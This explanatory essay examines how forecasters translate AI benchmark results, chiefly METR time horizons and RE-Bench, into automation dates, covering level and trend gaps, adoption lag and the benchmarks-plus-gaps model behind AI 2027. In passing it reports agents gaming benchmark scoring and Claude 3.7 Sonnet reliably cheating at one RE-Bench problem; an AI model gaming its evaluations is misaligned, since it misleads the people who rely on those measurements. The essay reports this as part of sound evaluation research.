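# The gap between AI benchmark scores and real-world usefulness in forecasts of automation

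## What is the gap, and why does a forecast depend on its size?

Most forecasts of when AI will automate some kind of work begin with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Real-world utility is how much a system contributes to work that someone wants done, judged by whether people accept the result, how much time it saves them or how much more they produce. A high score does not guarantee much utility, and forecasters disagree about how much utility a given score implies. Their differing assumptions shift the predicted dates by months or years.

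In early 2025, the leading models resolved roughly half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. But *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that models from that period slowed experienced developers by 19% in a trial by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anyone who knew only the benchmark score would have expected programmers to get more done with these models.

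Both results can be true at once. On SWE-bench, a model works alone on an isolated issue, and automated tests determine whether the fix counts. The trial timed people to measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up their work. An uplift of 2x means the same work takes half the time, and anything below 1x is a slowdown. Uplift is hard to pin down because people change what they do once they have the tool. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. A researcher who now builds ten charts where she used to build one has a large uplift in charts but perhaps very little in value.

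Benchmarks also saturate, which means that scores reach their maximum and no longer separate the best systems. In an interview, Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that models usually start out doing poorly on a benchmark, and developers improve them until the score reaches 100% or whatever ceiling the benchmark's errors allow. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. Saturation does not mean that anyone has automated the underlying job. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models had passed human performance on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were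 still useless for most tasks.

One way around saturation is to pool many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many of them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Pooling works because scores on seemingly unrelated benchmarks are highly correlated, though nobody is sure why. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests two explanations: a general factor akin to IQ, or AI companies working separately on every domain before each release. Which one is right matters to forecasters because only a general factor could be expected to carry over to work that no benchmark covers.

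### How METR computes a time horizon

A percentage or an ECI score doesn't translate naturally into work. METR's time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), is an attempt to provide that translation. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

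METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one contractor needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours rather than two and a half. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

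The AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the agent gamed the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with success depending on the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b · log₂ t))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the shorter t at which it equals 0.8.

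METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in early 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Taken at face value, these figures imply that, on a logistic curve, the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, from 4 to 1 at 4 hours to 2 to 1 at 8 hours and even odds at 16 hours.

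In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anything people must rely on, and that nobody has plotted the trend at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the estimate. It also expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. If METR is right about that, Marcus's objection is a reason to lower estimates of how long a task AI can reliably complete, but not yet a reason to lower estimates of how fast that length is growing.

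People misread the metric in other ways too. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's human times come from contractors who start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who has worked on the project for years would often be quicker.

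On this scale the frontier doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, possibly faster after 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, so the recent doubling time is roughly four months or a little over.

Recent models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper bound on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. The estimate for the early version of Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only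 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR now labels every measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of METR's evaluations, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. Others use an index, the ECI, to estimate horizons too long for METR's earlier tasks to measure. Among the models METR had measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to an increase of about five ECI points. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the index to put the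 best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred that figure from other benchmark results, not from timing a person and a model on the same 40-hour job.

### Level, trend and adoption lag

"The gap" can mean three different things, and people often answer an argument about one of them with evidence about another.

A gap in level is a difference between benchmark score and real-world performance at one moment. METR itself gives reasons to expect one. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and involve no colleagues. Its agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee,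 not even the two models at the top of the ECI. That is good evidence that a level gap exists, but the result doesn't measure the gap in units a forecaster could use, since a model that misses the standard could be slightly or far below it. Naam compares the 80% horizons inferred from ECI scores with success rates on real tasks inside AI companies, and finds the inferred horizons 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

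A gap in trend is a difference in how fast benchmark performance and real-world usefulness improve. Suppose that benchmark horizons double every four months and real-world horizons every eight. The ratio between them then doubles every eight months, so a level gap that was small at the start becomes large even if nothing else changes. Naam also claims a gap of this kind. He writes that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. The size of any trend gap at OpenAI therefore depends on what one compares this progress with.

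METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. Time horizons differed widely across these domains but grew exponentially at similar rates, which is consistent with domains differing in level but not much in trend. This supports the benchmark trend less than it appears to. METR warns that much of the data is less robust, and the other domains were also measured with benchmarks, so the comparison can't show whether AI improves faster on benchmarks as a group than on real work.

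Adoption lag is the delay between a system being able to do useful work and organisations using it for that work. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI systems into their workflows. Some respondents to expert surveys seem to expect a very long delay. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability. The 69 years between these dates should not all be read as adoption lag, because the same report says that changes of wording within a single definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, and some respondents may have interpreted the question about labour as a harder one.

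Adoption lag is easy to mistake for a level gap. If firms use AI only for what it could do a year ago, and horizons double every four months, then the work they get from it reflects a horizon one-eighth as long as the current one. An eightfold level gap would have the same effect. The two lead to different forecasts because an AI company that uses its newest model as soon as training ends has almost no adoption lag, but a level gap would still hold it back as it would other firms.

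### What each gap costs in months

If a model's horizon today is H₀ and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). Set that equal to the horizon that some job requires, H₁, and solve for t:

wait = d × log₂(H₁ / H₀)

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the two horizons, and d is the price of each in months.

If H₀ is 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR can measure, and H₁ is 167 hours, about one working month, then H₁ is 10.4 times H₀. That is 3.4 doublings, which would take about 13.5 months at four months each. The one-month target is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that a one-month horizon is enough to automate anything in particular.

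If there is also a level gap, so that real work demands a benchmark horizon g times its nominal length, the requirement becomes g × H₁. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the wait grows by d × log₂(g). A tenfold gap is a reasonable value to try, because Naam says people had earlier estimated that METR's human times differ from those of an expert in the particular field by a factor of up to ten. That is 3.3 doublings, which adds 13.3 months and brings the wait to about 27 months.

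Halving the growth rate does almost the same damage. With no level gap and eight months per doubling, the wait is again about 27 months. The near tie is a coincidence of this target, as a target of one working year (about 2,000 hours) makes plain:

| Assumption | Wait for a one-month horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend taken at face value | 13.5 months | 28 months |
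| Tenfold level gap | 27 months | 41 months |
| Half the growth rate | 27 months | 56 months |
| Twelve-month adoption lag | 25.5 months | 40 months |
| Tenfold level gap and half the growth rate | 54 months | 82 months |

The tenfold level gap adds 13.3 months to the forecast in both columns, because it adds the same number of doublings however far away the target was. Slower growth makes every doubling take longer, so the delay it causes grows with the distance to the target. It adds 13.5 months for the nearer target and 28 for the further one. Adoption lag is added at the end and does not depend on d. The gaps also compound. At eight months per doubling, the same tenfold level gap adds 27 months instead of 13.

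Under this formula, a large multiple delays a forecast by less than its size suggests. At four months per doubling, Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 add delays of 20 and 21 months. He himself notes that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. His case for much later dates therefore has to rest much more on the trend, for which he has a few months of company data, than on the level, where his numbers are more striking.

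A forecaster can tolerate some errors in METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or less than five months of progress at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which could change the trend's slope.

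The choice of d matters more. At METR's long-run figure of seven months per doubling, the one-month target is 24 months away instead of 13.5, even with no gap. The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, which is not quite true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Outside that flat stretch, his curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes, but extending that line from 16 hours to 167 is a guess.

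### Where forecasters stand

Forecasters in the small-gap camp extend the benchmark trend, raise the requirement somewhat to cover what the tests leave out, and arrive at dates no more than a few years away. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, works roughly like this, and Naam grants that *AI 2027* openly allowed for a significant difference between benchmark times and real ones. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. He writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors without people) less than a year away, but that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. In the large-gap camp, Naam thinks the benchmark trend misstates both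 the level and the pace of real work. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the graph is almost no evidence about mass automation either way, because the tasks are so contrived and the sample of human testers so small and biased. Most forecasters, including Greenblatt, are somewhere between the camps. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case that very fast progress in 2025 would bring horizons of eight hours by August. When GPT-5's horizon turned out to be a little over two hours, he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate and adjusted his timelines to that.

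## How do forecasters get from a benchmark score to an automation date?

The most direct way to allow for a level gap is to raise the horizon that automation requires and extrapolate as before. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) does this in one of the two models behind *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, guessed that an AI able to replace a leading company's programmers would have to complete real tasks that take the best people six months. He raised the requirement to ten years for METR's tasks because they leave out much of what real tasks involve, and METR's human testers were neither the best available nor familiar with the code. The increase is a factor of 20 in working hours, or 4.3 doublings, which adds about 19 months at his median doubling time of 4.5 months.

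A single multiplier is hard to argue about, because someone who thinks ten years is wrong has nothing more specific to disagree with. Lifland's 80% interval for the requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years. He put significantly more weight on the other model, which splits the multiplier into parts.

### The benchmarks + gaps argument

Lifland had sketched this approach earlier, in an online discussion of very short timelines, under the name "benchmarks + gaps". It starts with an endpoint concrete enough to forecast. Lifland chose AI that speeds up algorithmic progress at AI companies to about five times what it would be with only AI from 2024 or earlier. He thought that almost fully automating research engineering (implementing and monitoring experiments) would be enough to reach that speed, if the AI also chose experiments at least as well as the median researcher at such a company.

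The forecaster then takes the benchmark closest to that work, which for Lifland was RE-Bench, and predicts when AI systems will saturate it. Lifland gave a roughly 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2025. Next, the forecaster lists what a system that saturates the benchmark would still lack. Lifland's main candidates were the ability to do much longer tasks, to work with poor feedback, to handle large codebases, and to do all this much faster or more cheaply than people. He also allowed for gaps he hadn't thought of. The forecaster estimates how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, adds up the times, and adjusts the total for changes in computing power and for the help that AI itself gives to AI research.

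Lifland found it quite plausible that the whole sequence would be complete by the end of 2028. He was least sure how long it would take to cross the gaps. He wrote that the data on this were so limited that people with strong intuitions about long timelines could expect slow crossings without coming close to contradicting the data. He expected the argument to improve as researchers built harder benchmarks.

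### What RE-Bench tests

METR built RE-Bench to measure how far AI agents can automate AI research and development. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the goal is faster code in two of them, a lower loss (a measure of a model's error) in three, and a higher win rate in two. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to fine-tune GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model.

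Each problem is scored on a scale, with no pass mark. The working code provided scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so anyone who beats the expert scores above 1. METR collected about 70 baseline attempts by highly skilled engineers. With eight hours per problem, their median score was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22.

People and AI agents can both check their scores as they work, and agents rely heavily on this. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem, and the scoring function then picked the best one. Binksmith and colleagues put the cost at $1,300, slightly less than the $1,500 for a median human result. The price comparison is fair, but a company's engineers rarely have a program that can pick the best of 128 attempts.

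Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They dropped one because a model could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 at no more than human cost, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve. Even so, they expected a system at that level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it would sometimes do hours of work alone.

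The best RE-Bench score by the end of 2025 was 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved on five of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median respondent to a survey a year earlier had predicted 1.1. Stronger models that nobody tested might have scored higher, but 1.13 was still well below 1.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Thomas Larsen, both at the AI Futures Project, had expected a higher score, and the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did worst on the RE-Bench question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2025) shows a median date of July 2027 for a score of 1.5. If a model counts forward from saturation, later saturation delays every later date in its forecast.

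### What saturation leaves out

The endpoint of the *AI 2027* forecast, a superhuman coder, is more demanding than the one in Lifland's first sketch. A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The definition doesn't require the agents to decide which experiments are worth running.

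Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, list six gaps between RE-Bench saturation and that endpoint, and add an allowance for any they have missed. They give each gap a milestone harder than the one before, so that systems have to cross the gaps in order and the times can be added together. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated these times, as did FutureSearch, a forecasting company, which combined the views of two professional forecasters. The table gives each median in months, with the 80% interval in brackets.

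| Gap | What the system must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete clearly specified projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
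| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Unknown gaps | Whatever else is missing | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
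| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These figures are months of AI progress at the 2024 pace, so the calendar time can be much shorter or longer. The sums are only a rough guide to the total, because each estimate has a long tail of high values, which makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians.

The forecasters had better data for the time-horizon gap and for cost and speed than for the other gaps. They calculated the time-horizon gap from METR's trend. The middle of Lifland's range for the 80% horizon is about 2.7 hours at saturation and about 89 hours at the milestone, a difference of about five doublings. At three months per doubling, that takes 15 months, close to the 18 and 16 months that the simulations gave. The choice of doubling time also involved judgement. The forecasters shortened it from 4.5 months, their figure for the current doubling time,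 partly because the trend might have accelerated by then and partly because they thought a system good enough on METR's tasks would overshoot the milestone in other ways.

To account for engineering complexity, Lifland assumed that the size of codebase AI can handle doubles every three months. He judged the larger files and larger changes to be equivalent to a fourfold increase in code, which would take two doublings, or six months. He halved that to three months because the tasks would not be getting harder in other ways at the same time. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch doubts that this extrapolation works at all. To him, a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase seems qualitatively different from a small change. AI companies might have to create artificial examples of good large changes to train on, which he expects to be slow.

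The forecasters disagree most about feedback loops. FutureSearch points out that AI agents in RE-Bench called the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Agents that rely on such frequent scoring could perform much worse without it. Lifland tried to estimate this loss from what happens when RE-Bench agents can no longer submit many attempts and keep the best. He guessed ranges for how many months that restriction would set the agents back, how much of the full problem it represents, and how much of the problem earlier milestones would already have solved. He then asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges. The result was 0.8 to 45 months, which he accepted because it seemed roughly right.

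Jurkovic's figure is odder. He thought that keeping the best of many attempts was worth four to eight months and was about a third of the problem, which implies 12 to 24 months. He then assumed that systems able to do very long projects would already have covered half, which leaves 6 to 12. He also checked how far AI performance on METR's messier tasks lagged behind performance on its tidier ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks of under an hour and 7 months for longer tasks. All of these numbers are well above his median of three months. His median is so low because he thought that training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work, and extended his interval down to half a month to allow for that. The model uses a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of the two ends, and √(0.5 × 18) = 3. A forecaster who says that a gap might be tiny therefore pulls the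 central estimate down too, even if his evidence points to something larger. (FutureSearch's combined estimates don't follow this rule.)

Schwarz offers a rough argument for a longer delay. If a task takes a person six months, he finds it hard to see how researchers could take much less than six months to build an AI that does it, since people would need about that long to produce training examples or check results. The argument is strong if AI companies have to train on complete six-month projects, but much weaker if skills learned on shorter tasks carry over, and the forecasters disagree about whether they do. A related reply to Lifland's original argument is that skills nobody can measure will generally improve more slowly than skills that benchmarks cover.

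The disagreement about cost is easier to pin down, and future price data could show who was right. Epoch AI had found that the price of reaching a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold reduction takes about ten months. FutureSearch expected a drop closer to tenfold a year, which would stretch that to about 18 months. Lifland thought costs could fall faster than token prices alone suggest because agents would also need fewer tokens per task, and Jurkovic noted that developers might never let the first capable systems become very expensive.

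None of the forecasters expected much delay from parallel projects or specialisation. A system that can handle one huge codebase probably has most of the skills needed for several, and fine-tuning a model for a company's own work does not usually take long.

FutureSearch's total is 32 months larger than Lifland's, even though its time-horizon gap is the smallest of the three. Without that gap, the totals are 24.5 months for Lifland, 16.6 for Jurkovic and 61.9 for FutureSearch. The forecasters are fairly close on the time horizon, where they can use METR's trend, but differ widely on the total of the other gaps, most of which depend more on judgement. More data on METR's time horizons would narrow the disagreement about the time horizon but would not resolve most of the disagreement about the other gaps.

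### From months of progress to a calendar date

To get a date, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how fast AI progress will be compared with 2024. They assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. They expect algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time AI saturates RE-Bench. Lifland's median estimate for the speed when the superhuman coder arrives is 8.5 times that of 2024, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times.

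In between, the algorithmic speed grows exponentially with the share of the gap that AI has crossed. If s is that share, v₀ the algorithmic speed at saturation and v₁ the speed at the end, then

pace(s) = ½ × [1 + v₀ × (v₁ / v₀)^s]

and a total gap of G months takes

calendar time = G × ∫₀¹ ds / pace(s)

With Lifland's central values, v₀ = 1.17 and v₁ = 8.5, the overall pace rises from about 1.1 to 4.75 times that of 2024. The calendar time is then about 0.51 × G, which reduces his 42.5 months to about 22. With Jurkovic's values, the factor is 0.58, which reduces 32.6 months to 19. The difference between the two estimates falls from ten months to three because Lifland expects bigger gaps but also more help from AI in crossing them.

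The full simulation draws every input at random from its range, with high values for one gap tending to go with high values for the others. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029 and slows the human contribution to research from about 2028, on the assumption that spending and hiring can't keep growing as before. Finally, it subtracts about a month because companies have models internally before they release them. It produces these dates:

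| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench saturation (80% interval) | September 2025 to January 2031 | August 2025 to November 2026 | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Sum of median gaps, at the 2024 pace | 42.5 months | 32.6 months | 74.6 months |
| Median date for a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2027 | January 2032 |
| Median after factors outside the model | 2030 | 2028 | November 2033 |

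Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range for saturation, so the three-year difference between their model dates comes entirely from their assumptions about what happens afterwards. At Lifland's speeds, FutureSearch's extra 32 months would shrink to 16. The rest of the difference presumably comes from FutureSearch's longer tails and from the slowdown after 2028, which affects longer forecasts more often. In this model, a slow crossing delays the date directly and also pushes the remaining work into years when progress is slower.

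The ranges around the medians are very wide. Lifland's 80% interval ran from December 2025 to after 2050, and FutureSearch's from 2026 to after 2050. All three distributions had 2027 among their most likely years, so a scenario could feature a superhuman coder in 2027 even though most of the medians were later.

In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that each further gain in software requires more research effort than the last. This and several smaller changes moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030, although no benchmark score had changed. That 15-month shift is slightly more than the 13 months that a tenfold level gap adds at four months per doubling. The way a forecaster models AI's contribution to research can therefore matter as much as a large error in reading the benchmark.

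### Why start with benchmarks?

Benchmarks give forecasters their longest numerical record of AI progress. METR's time-horizon series goes back to 2019, and no comparable record exists of how much work AI does inside companies. People can also predict benchmark scores fairly well. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. They were about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Forecasts of real-world effects were more mixed, and one put AI companies' revenue at about half the true figure.

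This supports the first step of the method more than the later ones. RE-Bench itself had only a few scores to extrapolate from in April 2025. Predicting a score accurately also doesn't show that anyone can predict what happens after the score reaches its ceiling.

A forecast built on RE-Bench probably doesn't depend much on the quirks of five machine-learning problems, because another test of similar difficulty would likely have shown much the same progress. Scores on FrontierMath and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, are quite correlated with scores on the coding benchmarks, though the tasks look very different. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* notes that the ECI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and predicts benchmark performance well.

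A correlation between benchmark scores is weaker evidence about work outside the tests. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate across models released over several years. A high score on RE-Bench, for example, does not imply that AI can automate AI research. Epoch AI is cautious about this benchmark because its tasks have good feedback and rarely involve several things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

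Lifland replies that this is why the list of gaps exists. Each gap has a milestone that researchers could in principle measure. For example, they could take tasks that AI already does well, remove the unit tests, replace the instructions with a vague description, and see how far performance falls. Lifland and Jurkovic admit that when they wrote, no benchmark could settle their predictions, so nobody had tested the list. But it did help people identify why they disagreed. Schwarz, whose company's final median was five years later than Jurkovic's, endorses the method and can say which gaps account for the difference, which he couldn't have done with a single multiplier.

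### Is the list of gaps complete?

Critics of the method say that people have a poor record of listing what a job requires. When AI closes the gaps people have named, they notice others. Many once thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence, but it turned out to require very few of a human player's other abilities. If this pattern holds, any list of requirements written before a benchmark is saturated will be too short.

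*AI 2027* accepted the warning about chess but replied that, with most earlier benchmarks, it was clearer in advance that solving them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding. That seems fair for reading-comprehension tests. RE-Bench is much closer to the target job, which makes the unlisted part smaller but doesn't show how small it is.

The model includes a row for unknown gaps, which makes up 13% of the total for Lifland, 9% for Jurkovic and 20% for FutureSearch. Schwarz suggests that communication may be one of these gaps. Even when people have chosen the project, a team of agents still has to decide which approach to try first, divide the work and put the results together. If the assumptions about AI assistance hold, an overlooked gap would delay the forecast date by less than its full length. For example, if Lifland had missed a gap as large as FutureSearch's 18-month feedback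 gap, it would delay the superhuman coder by about nine months at the speeds he assumes.

Some critics said the forecast left out the ability to come up with new ideas and research paradigms. RE-Bench problems reward better use of known methods. If transformative AI requires a conceptual breakthrough, AI could soon automate the routine part of research but not the inventive part, which would then limit how fast research advances. Lifland replied that he was forecasting automated engineering and had never assumed the existing paradigm would be enough. He guessed that very cheap experiments would make new paradigms arrive sooner. He agreed that if nearly all important progress comes from new paradigms, benchmark trends are less useful for predicting the dates.

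I would separate two forecasts here, one for superhuman coding and one for whatever follows it.

 The objection does little to the first and a good deal of damage to the second.

### Does the arithmetic hold up?

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the model's code and published a long critique. Its main target was the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland gave 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a geometric series. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together, however many there are, take

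4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, even if it starts at a nanosecond. The target also makes little difference. In the time-horizon model, Lifland requires a horizon of ten years, about 80 times Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half. The longer requirement delays the forecast date by 29 months if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, but by only 8 months on the accelerating curve.

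Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that acceleration is plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They conceded that the choice of exact curve was fairly arbitrary. The critic answered that on this curve AI would eventually go from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, without enough new data, computing power or researchers to explain the jump.

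This objection weakens the time-horizon model far more than the model with gaps, which uses the curve for only about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a steady rate and just over 12 with acceleration.

Other parts of the critique do apply to the model with gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and projected saturation in 2026. The critic pointed out that the data could not establish that ceiling. When the ceiling was estimated from the data instead, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably rejected that lower ceiling, because human experts had already scored much higher. The simulation, however, used the forecasters' own date ranges, which the curve had informed, and not the curve itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed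 that they should have explained this more clearly. They also agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, and was partly left over from a version written before METR's time-horizon paper.

The critic also applied the formula for AI assistance to past years. The formula implied that AI research in early 2025 was well over 50% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3% to 30%. One commenter suggested keeping the human contribution separate and letting only the AI contribution grow exponentially, which would remove the contradiction. Lifland and Kokotajlo had not examined this part closely, and said it mostly concerned the version before the May update.

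The forecasters paid the critic a $500 bounty. They admitted that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of the model, and they withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. They still considered the model the least bad one available, and thought that estimating an important factor by judgement was better than leaving it out. The critic thought that so many unsupported guesses made the model worse than a simple extrapolation. Lifland at first expected the critique to make little difference to his median, but later wrote that the resulting changes might move it significantly.

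## Why might work that is hard to check improve more slowly?

Lifland's sketch used the recent pace of progress to estimate how long AI would take to cross each gap. One reply in the same online discussion, in early 2025, argued that such estimates will be too short for every gap. According to the reply, AI companies work hardest on skills they can measure, which become benchmarks, so the gaps that forecasters list are skills that companies can't measure. The observed pace therefore comes from skills that companies could optimise, and is a biased guide to the others. The argument is that hard-to-measure skills improve more slowly (a gap in trend), and it would hold even if they lagged only slightly today (a gap in level).

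The commenter argued mostly from experience. They said Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have beaten them in a coding competition and perhaps on SWE-bench Verified, but couldn't do their job for a day, or probably even an hour, without constant guidance. They struggled to name what the model lacked, but suggested taste, agency and the ability to see what matters in a messy situation. This vagueness makes the claim hard to check, but we would expect it if the argument is right, because somebody would soon build a benchmark for any skill that people could state precisely.

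Their other example was GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing, and 18 months later the best models beat PhD-level experts. The commenter thought an outsider who saw only those scores would greatly overrate the new models as research assistants and greatly underrate GPT-4. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks, said something similar on an Epoch AI podcast. If he had been told in 2020 that AI would be able to answer such questions, he would have predicted much bigger economic effects than people saw when models were scoring around 50%.

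### Do measured skills pull ahead of the rest?

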